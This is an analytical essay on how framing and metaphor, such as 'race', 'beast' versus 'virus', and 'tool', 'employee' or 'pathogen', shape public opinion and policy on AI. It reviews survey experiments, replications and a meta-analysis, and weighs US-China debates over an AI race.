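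Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. They ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 people, most of them American. One group read five headlines with their opening lines about catastrophe, another read five about present harms, and a third read five about benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. Later versions of the experiment also asked how likely and how serious each harm would be.

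The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, people who read about catastrophe even rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing present harms, perhaps because bad news about one aspect of AI makes other aspects seem worse.

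In the second experiment, catastrophe headlines lowered the rated seriousness of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which gives the distraction hypothesis some support. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and the fall narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number tested. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found a rise of 0.11. Its margin of error extends down to a fall of about 0.2, so a true fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely. Headlines carry news as well as emphasis, so this study also can't separate their effects, but the distraction hypothesis predicts a fall from either.

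Critics of extinction talk could reply that they worry about attention rather than ratings, since someone can rate two dangers equally serious and give all their time to one of them. A regulator has a limited budget and a newspaper has one front page, so attention is scarce in these institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether extinction talk diverts funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

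The argument that talk of extinction distracts institutions from AI's present harms also has gaps, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines. One version holds that such talk feeds hype and investment. But the success of ChatGPT could explain the investment, and faster development could then explain the talk. Even if the talk did attract money, it's unclear why more investment would stop anyone from dealing with present harms. Another version blames the prominence of technology executives in policy debates. Executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could well distract from present harms, but that counts against talk of extinction only if the talk made them prominent. The paper accepts that some distraction is possible when people talk abstractly about systems that don't exist yet and openly play down current harms.

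### When the same information divides people

So far, the weights in the weighting model have come from the text, but readers also bring their own. Suppose two people read a balanced article about the bacteria, and one cares more about free enterprise while the other cares more about restraining business. The first could end up at +1.9 and the second at −0.9.

Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) found a similar pattern in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*. In December 2006, more than 80 per cent of the Americans they surveyed had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. About 1,500 participants read only a two-sentence description of it. About 350 others also read a paragraph on benefits, such as faster computers and better treatments for disease, and one on risks, such as particles that might be harmful to breathe.

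The researchers had measured two kinds of values. Individualists favour markets and private choice, while communitarians give more weight to collective interests. Hierarchs are comfortable with established authority, and egalitarians resent inequality. Participants rated nanotechnology from 1 (the risks greatly outweigh the benefits) to 4 (the benefits greatly outweigh the risks).

| Group | Description only | Balanced information | Difference |
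|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 | +0.11 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 | −0.16 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |

The overall average barely moved because two opposite shifts largely cancelled out. Kahan and colleagues say the results "strongly confirmed" that people polarise along cultural lines, which somewhat overstates the evidence. The shifts were small, the group that read the information was small, and the tests were one-sided, which makes significance easier to reach. Even with one-sided tests, the divergence between hierarchs and egalitarians did not reach the usual 5 per cent threshold.

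It is also unclear whether weights were responsible. Kahan and colleagues think people adjust their factual beliefs to suit their values, because it's easier to believe that something they admire is safe. In the model, that would be a change in *v*. A single question about whether risks outweigh benefits cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

The study does undermine the popular, optimistic idea that the public will warm to nanotechnology as it learns more. The average rating among people unfamiliar with the technology was 2.51 both with and without the balanced information. Among people who had read only the description, 81 per cent of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, against 47 per cent of everyone else. But familiar people also worried less about guns, mad cow disease and pornography, which reading about nanotechnology would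 not explain. Probably people who worry little about risk in general were more inclined to read up on nanotechnology.

AI had not divided Americans in this way when researchers last looked. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reported in June 2025 that views of AI were less polarised than views of climate science, and a survey report from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) also describes AI as not polarised. The speeches that Battiston and colleagues tested brought people's views closer together. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among people who had started out pessimistic, and the other speeches raised fears of job losses mostly among optimists. These results may differ from those for nanotechnology because a one-sided speech gives its opponents something new to think about, whereas readers on either side of a debate can pick what they like from a balanced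 text. This is only a guess, because the two studies differ in many other ways.

### Rival frames and fading effects

In most experiments people see one frame, but in a public debate they usually hear several. Bingaman and colleagues summarise Chong and Druckman's research on this situation as showing that one frame alone can pull opinion in its direction, while two opposed frames can cancel each other out. If reading both articles about the bacteria left the reader with equal weights, the attitude would be 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−3) = +0.5, between the +1.9 and −0.9 that each article produced alone.

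Opposing frames don't always cancel out. Chong and Druckman found that a frame's strength, meaning how convincing people find it, matters more than how often they hear it. A company could repeat a weak argument for its bacteria all year and still lose to one strong argument about whether they can be recalled.

The experiments on AI so far provide little evidence on whether opposing frames cancel out. People who read both of Bingaman's sentences averaged 2.55, between the two one-sided groups but not significantly different from either. Each sentence alone had so little effect that there was hardly anything to cancel. Battiston and colleagues included a speech that set out both the hopes and the fears, and it raised demand for intervention by 4.0 points. Exact cancelling would have given about 2 points, halfway between the effects of hopes alone (−2.6) and fears alone (+6.7), so the fears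 seem to have kept more of their effect. However, one politician mentioning both sides is a poor stand-in for two rivals.

Chong and Druckman found that timing also matters. When days or weeks separated two opposed messages, most people leaned towards the more recent one because the effect of the earlier message had faded. People who had thought carefully about the first message were more likely to stick with it. A campaigner who speaks last may therefore have an advantage that would not show up in an experiment with both messages on one page.

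Of these experiments on AI, only the one by Battiston and colleagues measured whether the effects faded. They questioned 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found that the speeches no longer made any detectable difference to opinions on policy. A follow-up of that size would very probably have detected the original effects if they had lasted in full, but it could easily have missed effects half as large. In the meantime, Donald Trump had also won the American election and Germany's government had collapsed, so people had many other things to think about.

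Battiston and colleagues compare this with earlier findings that the effects of information last longer than those of priming, which only brings a topic to mind. The weighting model predicts the same, because a change in weights lasts only while the consideration stays prominent, whereas someone who has learned a fact may remember it. But news coverage can repeat a frame every day for years, and none of these experiments reproduced that repetition.

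### Legislators as the audience

Only a few thousand people in the United States vote on laws about AI, and they are difficult to recruit for surveys. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment that reached them by email instead. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to send each of about 7,300 state legislators one of six emails, chosen at random. All the emails offered further reading and a place at a webinar on AI.

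Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and a control version only introduced the think tank. Some emails emphasised economic and geopolitical competition, while others emphasised ethics and social effects. The full paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, reports that expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent over the control email and stories raised it by 34 per cent. These increases are relative, so if 10 legislators in every 100 had responded to the control email, about 13 would have responded to each of the other two types.

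Legislators of both parties engaged with the emails about ethics as much as with those about competition, although much of the policy debate had treated AI as a tool of innovation. Legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI engaged more, whether the email offered a story or expert information. The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks, registrations and attendance, and a legislator may click on a link out of curiosity or alarm, or to find out what the other side is saying. The experiment therefore shows that both subjects could get a legislator's attention, but not whether either would change a vote.

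The evidence on members of Congress is observational. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared 4.9 million public tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 from Congress. He sorted them by whether they discussed innovation, ethics or international competition, then checked whether a rise in one group's attention predicted a later rise in the other's. Public attention to AI in general and public talk of innovation both predicted attention in Congress, but public talk of ethics did not.

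About 28 per cent of Congress's tweets on AI raised ethical questions, compared with 5 per cent of the public's, so this was not because Congress ignored ethics. Members must have taken up the subject for other reasons, perhaps because of staff, experts or campaign groups. Schiff cautions that such patterns over time are only weak evidence of cause. They also predate ChatGPT. His dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI*, finds that ethics received a good deal of attention in American policy discussions but was often treated as part of concerns about innovation and competition.

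## How a metaphor leads people to conclusions

Emphasis works on considerations that a text presents. According to claim 3, a metaphor such as "the bacteria are settlers" can also lead people to conclude things about the bacteria that nobody has said.

### From source to target

The psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, published in 1983, describes how people draw such conclusions. Applied to the bacteria, it has three steps:

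1. The speaker chooses a source that the listener already knows about, in this case human colonists.
2. The listener matches parts of the source to parts of the target. The colonists correspond to the bacteria, the land to the soil, and the earlier inhabitants to the microbes that already live there.
3. The listener assumes that what holds among the parts of the source also holds among the parts of the target. Colonists drove out the earlier inhabitants, so the bacteria will drive out the native microbes.

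The result of step 3 may be true, but the product description never mentioned native microbes, and someone would have to examine the soil to find out. In Gentner's theory, people mostly carry over relations between things, such as one driving out another, and leave behind the properties of the things themselves, such as wearing boots. Relations carry over most readily when they belong to a connected system, such as a chain of causes. *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) cites an example in which people reasoned differently about electricity depending on whether a description compared it to flowing water or to a teeming crowd.

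In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), George Lakoff and Mark Johnson argued that a metaphor highlights some features of its target and hides others, because the source fits the target only in part. Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019) give examples about the economy in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*. An "economic storm" suggests trouble that nobody can control, while a "debt virus" suggests trouble that politicians could cure. Lakoff and Johnson also made the stronger claim that people think about abstract matters largely through metaphors. Much of the support for this claim comes from analysing language, which is weak evidence about thought, since a person can "attack" an argument without thinking of war.

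The philosopher Donald Schön used the term "generative metaphors" for metaphors that shape what people take the problem to be. His main example was American housing policy. Planners in the 1950s described slums as blighted, as if the neighbourhood had a disease, and the remedy was to clear the whole area and rebuild it. Critics described the same streets as natural communities, which planners ought to protect. Each description implied a remedy, so neither side had to argue for its remedy separately. Calling the development of AI a race likewise suggests going faster.

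### An AI system as tool, employee or pathogen

Suppose a letting agency uses an AI system to answer tenants' messages and order repairs. One weekend the system misreads a message and sends a locksmith to change the locks on the wrong flat, so the family who live there spend two nights in a hotel. Three metaphors for the system lead to different conclusions about what should happen next.

| Question | Tool | Employee | Pathogen |
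|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the family? | The agency if it used the system carelessly, or the developer if the system was defective | The agency, even if its managers did nothing wrong, because employers generally answer for what staff do at work | Whoever let the system out without proper containment |
| Who may have one? | Anyone who can buy it, perhaps with a licence for dangerous models | Any business, but it must decide which keys, accounts and files the system may use | A few licensed laboratories |
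| Who oversees it? | An inspector before it goes on sale, and the user afterwards | A supervisor, who checks its work and gives it more freedom as it earns trust | A public authority, which watches for outbreaks and can order a quarantine |

All nine answers come from what people know about power drills, clerks and microbes. People can reach them without learning anything more about the AI system, so those who agree about everything that happened that weekend could still disagree about who should pay.

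Each metaphor also hides something. The tool metaphor hides the system's decision to call a locksmith, and it may leave the family without compensation if the system had no defect and the agency took reasonable care. The employee metaphor fills that gap, but an AI system has no wages to lose, and the agency could run a thousand copies that all make the same mistake. The pathogen metaphor highlights copying and spread, so it better fits a system whose files have leaked onto the internet, but it hides the fact that the agency wanted the system and benefits from it.

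A legislature does not have to choose between these metaphors. It could require tests before sale, as for a tool, and also make the agency pay for the system's mistakes, as for an employee. It could defend the second rule without mentioning employees, by arguing that the agency profits from the system and is in a good position to prevent mistakes. People may get the idea for a rule from a metaphor and then support the rule for other reasons.

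People outside legislatures also connect metaphors with policies. *From tools to thieves* notes that some people call AI a powerful tool and want it integrated into the workforce, while others see it as a threat to their livelihoods and may want restrictions. But their metaphors could simply express opinions they already held, so experiments are a better test of claim 3.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

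The best-known experiments of this kind are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky first asked 28 people how a city should deal with a literal wild beast or virus. Everyone who imagined the beast wanted to capture it and then kill or cage it, while everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it from spreading.

The researchers then gave 485 students a paragraph about a fictional city. It began either "Crime is a wild beast preying on the city of Addison" or "Crime is a virus infecting the city of Addison", and later described crime as either "lurking in" or "plaguing" every neighbourhood. Both versions gave the same figures, including a rise in murders from 330 to over 500 in three years. The students wrote down what Addison should do. Coders who did not know which version each student had read then sorted the answers into enforcement (such as more police and harsher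 sentences) and reform (such as reducing poverty and improving schools). Enforcement made up 74 per cent of the answers after the beast version and 56 per cent after the virus version.

A second experiment, with 253 Americans recruited online, varied only one word in the first sentence, "beast" or "virus". The gap was almost as large, at 71 per cent for "beast" and 54 per cent for "virus". In another experiment, 178 people chose one of four topics to investigate before advising the city. Of those who had read "beast", 40 per cent chose police or prisons, compared with 22 per cent of those who had read "virus".

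Two changes to the procedure removed the effect. When participants supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a paragraph without either word, 64 and 65 per cent respectively proposed enforcement. The metaphor also made no detectable difference when it came in the last sentence instead of the first. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that a metaphor guides how people read whatever comes after it. For example, the statement that the city's "defense systems have weakened" could refer to walls or to an immune system. This fits Gentner's account, because readers can match parts only if the text supplies them.

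Few participants thought the metaphor had influenced them. Asked to mark the most influential part of the text, 3 per cent of the students chose the metaphor, as did between 7 and 15 per cent of participants in the later experiments. Most chose the crime statistics. Thibodeau and Boroditsky call the metaphor's influence "covert", but most of these people could have been right that it hadn't influenced them, because a gap of 18 points requires it to have changed the answers of only about one person in five.

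Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, gave participants a list of policies, in case the metaphor affected only which idea came to mind first. Across three experiments with 939 people, 42 per cent of those who read about crime as a "beast" ranked an enforcement policy first, compared with 31 per cent of those who read about it as a "virus". Two of the experiments included a memory test, in which just under half of participants could recall the metaphor or a related word. Those who had forgotten it chose a policy that matched it 56 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for those who remembered. So the effect doesn't depend on remembering the word, although people may have noticed it and then forgotten it.

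### A failed replication and a reply

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four experiments with the one-word version and added a third wording, "Crime is a problem". The first experiment was in Dutch with 253 people, and the others were in English with 259, 252 and 1,026 Americans. Half of the participants read a paragraph without the other suggestive phrases, in which a plain statement about security measures replaced "defense systems have weakened".

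None of the four experiments found an effect of the metaphor, with or without those phrases. In the largest, enforcement was the first choice of 53 per cent of "beast" readers, 55 per cent of "virus" readers and 56 per cent of "problem" readers. In the two experiments that measured opinions beforehand, support for enforcement rose after people read the paragraph, whichever word it contained. Reading about a crime wave may therefore affect opinions more than the metaphor does. But the earlier question was about the country's ten largest cities and the later one was about a single city in trouble, which could explain some of the rise.

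The original researchers replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015). Their main objection concerned one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes with community outreach. Raters in 2011 had placed it at 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), but new raters in 2014 put it at 37, so Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform. When they combined the relevant part of Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with a new one of their own, 34.0 per cent of "beast" readers and 29.6 per cent of "virus" readers chose enforcement.

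The new ratings are a fair reason to recode the answers, but the result is fragile. Under the old coding, the combined data showed the opposite effect, with "virus" readers favouring enforcement more than "beast" readers did. Under the new coding, the difference between the two percentages is not significant on its own, but it reached significance in a statistical model that also included characteristics such as age, sex and political affiliation. The metaphor clearly changed the popularity of neighbourhood watches, which 32 per cent of "virus" readers and 20 per cent of "beast" readers chose.

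In a further experiment, Thibodeau and Boroditsky left out the disputed policy and asked 521 people to choose between more street patrols and better education. Among "beast" readers, 61.0 per cent chose patrols, compared with 53.4 per cent of "virus" readers, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

| Study | What participants did | "Beast": enforcement | "Virus": enforcement | Gap in points |
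|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011 | Proposed a solution (several metaphorical words) | 74% | 56% | 18 |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011 | Proposed a solution (one word) | 71% | 54% | 17 |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013 | Ranked four or five policies | 42% | 31% | 11 |
| Steen and colleagues, 2014, largest experiment | Ranked five policies | 53% | 55% | −2 |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, combined data | Ranked five policies, with one recoded | 34% | 30% | 4 |
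| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015 | Chose between two policies | 61% | 53% | 8 |

Steen and colleagues' largest experiment would very probably have detected a gap of 11 points, but it had only about an even chance of detecting one of 8. It is therefore good evidence against the larger effects reported earlier, but weak evidence against the smaller ones reported later. The original researchers also came to report a smaller effect relative to that of political affiliation. In 2011 they reported that the metaphor shifted opinion by more than the gap between Republicans and Democrats. In 2015 the metaphor made a difference of 5 to 7 points, while Republicans were 10 to 20 points more likely than others to choose enforcement.

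In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) returned to the original task, asking 115 people to write their own proposals. They report a successful replication, but about a quarter of the answers mixed reform and enforcement equally. The effect was significant in a one-sided test that excluded those answers. When they included them, as the original study had done, the effect was not significant.

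### How much of the effect survives

Brugman and colleagues combined 91 experiments on political topics, with 34,783 participants in total. They included only experiments that compared a metaphorical message with a non-metaphorical one, so they left out the 2011 crime experiments but used all four by Steen and colleagues. On average, the metaphorical messages shifted people in the expected direction by a *d* of 0.11.

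That average combines two kinds of study. In 55 studies, the message contained metaphorical words, such as "under fire" for a currency in crisis, and the average effect was only 0.04. The other 36 used what Brugman and colleagues call metaphorical concepts, and their average effect was 0.22. One example is news coverage that treats an election as a game by focusing on who is ahead in the polls, with or without words like "neck and neck". But a story about polls reports different facts from a story about policies. By the definitions used here, much of the difference between the two stories is emphasis framing, so the 0.22 supports claim 2 at least as much as claim 3.

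Publication bias may have inflated these figures somewhat. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects. The average effect was 0.13 in journal articles and 0.05 in dissertations and other outlets, though this difference was just short of statistical significance. One standard correction for missing studies did not change the overall figure.

The best estimate for the effect of using a single metaphorical word instead of plain wording is a *d* of about 0.04. With an effect of that size, a random reader of the metaphor has about a 51 per cent chance of being closer to its conclusion than a random reader of the plain version. Two rival metaphors can move readers in opposite directions, so the gap between their readers may be larger. Some of the later crime studies in English found no such gap, and the others found one of 4 to 8 percentage points.

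Metaphorical words affected beliefs, such as who is to blame or how serious a threat is, more than attitudes, such as which policy to support (effect sizes of 0.27 and 0.03). Gentner's theory would roughly predict this, because step 3 produces a belief about the target and people may still want the same policy afterwards. The estimate for beliefs is imprecise, with a margin of error from 0.06 to 0.48.

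Steen and colleagues suggest that a metaphor may matter only when readers need it to make sense of the subject, and most people can understand a crime wave without one. If so, metaphors could have stronger effects for a technology that people barely understand, but the meta-analysis gives this idea little support. Metaphorical concepts had about half as much effect for topics in science and education as for other topics (0.11 against 0.23), and metaphorical words had similarly small effects whatever the topic. Thibodeau and Boroditsky point out that their experiments tested a single word, while people in public debate repeat and extend a metaphor and add supporting information. That could well produce larger shifts, but the supporting information would account for part of them.

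### Fifty-five comparisons for AI

Writers on technology policy usually credit metaphors with far more influence than this. Matthijs Maas, who wrote *AI is Like…* for the Institute for Law & AI, makes a detailed case for it. He sorts his 55 comparisons into five groups according to what they describe:

- what AI is, such as a brain, a black box or an alien
- how it works, such as an agent or "autocomplete on steroids"
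- how people relate to it, such as a tool, an animal or a slave
- what people use it for, such as a judge, a weapon or the new electricity
- its side effects, such as pollution of the information people find online

Maas lists what each comparison brings to policymakers' attention. Calling AI a judge raises questions of due process. Calling it a black box draws attention to how little people understand it, but can hide the human decisions behind it. The list also includes terms that can be literally true of AI, such as "software" and "labor substitute."

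Maas argues that such comparisons affect policy at five stages, for which he offers different kinds of evidence.

| Stage | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | The phrase "computer on wheels" helped to keep engineers interested in electric cars after General Motors cancelled its own | Case history |
| Research on a technology's effects | Comparing software code to legal text helped legal scholars to study what code does in society | Scholarly argument |
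| The regulatory agenda | Vivid accounts of injuries helped campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines, but did less for the campaign against "killer robots" | Case history |
| Policymaking | "Beast" and "virus" changed proposals on crime; comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified organisms influenced early debates on nanotechnology | One experiment and case history |
| Legislation and courts | American courts treated search engines like newspaper editorials in censorship cases | Case history and legal scholarship |

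Maas describes only one experiment, the 2011 crime study, which supports his account of the policymaking stage. He notes that enforcement remained the more popular answer in that study even among people who read "virus". He also says that metaphors influence how investors judge start-ups, but he doesn't describe a test of this.

Case histories can cover decades of repetition, which no survey experiment can, but it is hard to separate the metaphor's effect from other causes. In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigns against American ideas denounced cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Philosophers rejected its comparison between humans and machines, and Soviet scientists came to treat computers as "tools to think with" rather than "thinking machines". The Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. Maas presents this as a case of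 a metaphor holding back a field, but political hostility could explain both the choice of metaphor and the slow progress. Scholars also tend to study striking examples. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, found that the metaphors in analyses of real political language were typically more negative and extreme than those in experiments.

The case for the legal stage is stronger, because courts use analogy openly as a method. When a judge decides that a new thing is relevantly like an old one, the rules for the old one apply. A comparison can therefore decide a whole case, whereas in a survey it might change a few answers in a hundred. A 1996 American law protects online services from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's developer may share some of that protection if a court likens the chatbot to a search engine, but may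 be liable for the chatbot's false statements if the court decides that it creates content of its own.

The parties to a lawsuit, unlike most readers of the Addison paragraph, know which comparison is being made and have good reason to challenge it. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the generators "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of the artists' work. Critics of that description replied that the systems store no such copies and are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. The collage comparison implies copying, whereas seeing the system as an inspector supports the argument that copyright law does not apply or that the use is fair. The judge can reject both comparisons, or may pick one because it supports the result that already seemed right.

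## The "race" metaphor in AI policy

*America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) opens by saying that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It compares this race to the space race and says that America and its allies must win it. If metaphors lead people to conclusions (claim 3), this one should make governments reluctant to do anything that slows AI down, and critics blame it for that reluctance.

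### What "race" implies

Three features of a running race are each hard to apply to AI: everyone follows one track to a finish line, one runner wins, and anyone who slows down risks losing.

American officials have disagreed about the goal of the AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article critical of the metaphor, describes two versions. Under President Biden, influential officials thought the contest was about who would build AGI first, so they restricted China's access to advanced chips. Under President Trump, several officials doubted that AGI was near. For David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", which is a reason to sell chips abroad. People could therefore use the same metaphor to defend opposite policies. The Trump administration has since changed course. In November 2026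 it was tightening chip restrictions again, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

AI also keeps improving and, like electricity, has no obvious finish line. The best candidate for one is superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, because some writers think the first country to build it could dominate all the others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes this possibility seriously but also reports doubts about it. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, and others expect espionage to erase any lead. Without a finish line, a country can lead the race but not win it. Werbach (2025) argues in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that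 the Biden administration treated AI as a race America could lead, while the Trump administration treats it as one America can win.

An AI race may have several winners, or none. A country that adopts AI second can still use it to run factories and treat diseases. Only one country can have military dominance, but Rendall and colleagues warn that a race for it could end with humans losing control of AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the belief in a decisive military advantage is itself a reason not to race, partly because it raises the risk of war between great powers.

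The race metaphor's most important implication for policy is that slowing down is harmful. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) breaks this claim into three assumptions: that a lead lasts, that safety rules slow developers down, and that the extra speed does more for national security than the rules would. Abiri disputes the first with figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in 13 months. But a small gap could just as well alarm someone who wants to stay ahead, since a short delay might then lose the lead. Abiri disputes the second by arguing that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, though much of the research on this question concerns environmental rules. Whether the third holds depends on what the rules prevent. For example, a rule that stops a model from helping terrorists make a biological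 weapon protects the country that adopts it, regardless of which country is ahead.

Real races also have rules. A drug test doesn't put a sprinter at a disadvantage if all the other sprinters must pass one too. But in AI, no referee has authority over both the United States and China.

### Race, arms race and competition

"Competition" is the broadest term people use for the rivalry over AI. Car makers, for example, compete for customers indefinitely, and several can prosper at once. A race, by contrast, ends, and speed decides the result. In an arms race, each state builds up weapons in response to the other's, so both can end up poorer and no safer, and there is usually no finish line. "Race" therefore suggests going faster, while "arms race" may also bring to mind treaties that limit weapons.

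Each term fits some part of AI. Companies that sell chatbots are competing, laboratories that each want to reach AGI first are racing, and two armies that develop autonomous weapons in response to each other are in an arms race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, who argues that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. People cause confusion when they take evidence of one kind of rivalry as evidence of another. A popular Chinese chatbot shows that a Chinese company competes well, but not that China's government is racing to superintelligence.

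### How talk of a race could start one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treat talk of a race as a danger separate from any actual race. They worry that developers will cut corners on safety and governance and that the risk of conflict will grow. People who believe they are in a race have a motive to cut corners whether or not the belief is true. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a limited pool of researchers and China announcing its ambition to lead the world in AI. They also look for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

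A simple model from game theory shows when talk could start a race. Suppose two governments each decide whether to develop AI carefully or to hurry, and each values the possible outcomes like this:

| | The rival is careful | The rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| We are careful | 4 | 0 |
| We hurry | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability, in one government's opinion, that its rival will hurry. The expected values are:

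- careful: 4 × (1 − *p*) + 0 × *p* = 4 − 4*p*
- hurry: 3 × (1 − *p*) + 2 × *p* = 3 − *p*

Being careful has the higher expected payoff as long as *p*, the chance that the other side hurries, is below 1/3. A government that puts this chance at 20 per cent will be careful (3.2 against 2.8), and one that puts it at 50 per cent will hurry (2.5 against 2.0). If talk of a race raises both governments' estimates from 20 to 50 per cent, both will hurry, and the talk will have caused the race.

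This result depends on hurrying alone being worth 3 in the table. If it were worth 5, because the only country to hurry would gain a decisive advantage, hurrying would be better whatever the rival did, and talk would make no difference. So the dispute over the word "race" is partly about how much a country could gain by hurrying alone.

### The case against the word

Critics doubt that China is running this race. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win". Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, as a serious state project to build AGI would need to do. Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet appear set on racing to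 superintelligence.

The critics also ask who benefits from the metaphor. In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Transformer describes a campaign website, funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data. These examples are better evidence of how the metaphor spread than of whether it is wrong, because companies can also profit from true claims.

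Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a Chinese version of the case in *Beyond the AI Race*. Xiao objects that the metaphor hides how much the two countries' AI industries depend on each other, puts speed ahead of safety, and encourages each government to see the other's precautions as hostile. Xiao accepts that the countries will keep competing but wants them to manage shared risks separately, in small practical steps.

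The race metaphor may also reinforce itself. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, describe how talk of a race justifies policies whose results people then cite as proof of the race. Nvidia made a weaker chip for the Chinese market because of American export controls. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model on those chips. American officials took its success as a reason for more controls, while Chinese state media took it as proof that the controls had failed.

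### The case for the word

Defenders of the metaphor can reply that the rivalry came before most of the talk of a race. In 2017, China's State Council set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and even Transformer dates American fears of losing a race to that plan. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*, saw Xi's appearance at a July 2026 conference as a sign that Beijing was making AI a pillar of its geopolitical strategy.

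Their main argument is about what happens if America loses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that China could overtake America economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. He proposed that a group of allied countries develop AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to key chips. On this view, what Chinese plans leave out today matters little, because a government can rewrite a plan in a month but its rivals would need years to catch up. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave a more immediate reason in November 2026. AsiaOne reports his view that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already being used in cyberattacks.

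One can also accept that there is a race and reject the advice to speed up. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) treats the contest over AGI as real, though its experts disagree about where the greatest risks lie. It proposes new forms of governance, such as an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses.

### How Washington and Beijing describe AI

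American and Chinese officials speak of AI quite differently. If "race" simply described a rivalry, one might expect both sides to use the word.

| Date | Country | Document or speaker | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | China | New Generation AI Development Plan | The aim is to be a world leader in AI by 2030 |
| 2023 | US | President Biden's executive order | Realising AI's benefits "requires mitigating its substantial risks" |
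| July 2025 | US | AI Action Plan | "It is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" |
| Summer 2025 | China | AI+ framework | AI is "a new focus of international competition" and an engine of economic development |
| March 2026 | China | 15th Five-Year Plan | China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" |
| July 2026 | China | President Xi, speech in Shanghai | "A symphony of international cooperation", not a solo performance |
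| 2026 | US | President Trump | "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" |

The Chinese documents refer to competition and leading, but not to a race with one winner. Werbach quotes Xi urging China to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI, which is closer to Biden's view than to Trump's.

This comparison has limits. The audiences differ, and talk of a symphony suited the occasion of Xi's (2026) *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, in which he offered foreign guests training places and help with weather warnings. He also called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", probably with American chip controls in mind. The Chinese vocabulary also has its own images of speed, as when Xi compared AI to a "fine steed" that gallops with both speed and stability.

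### What would settle the dispute

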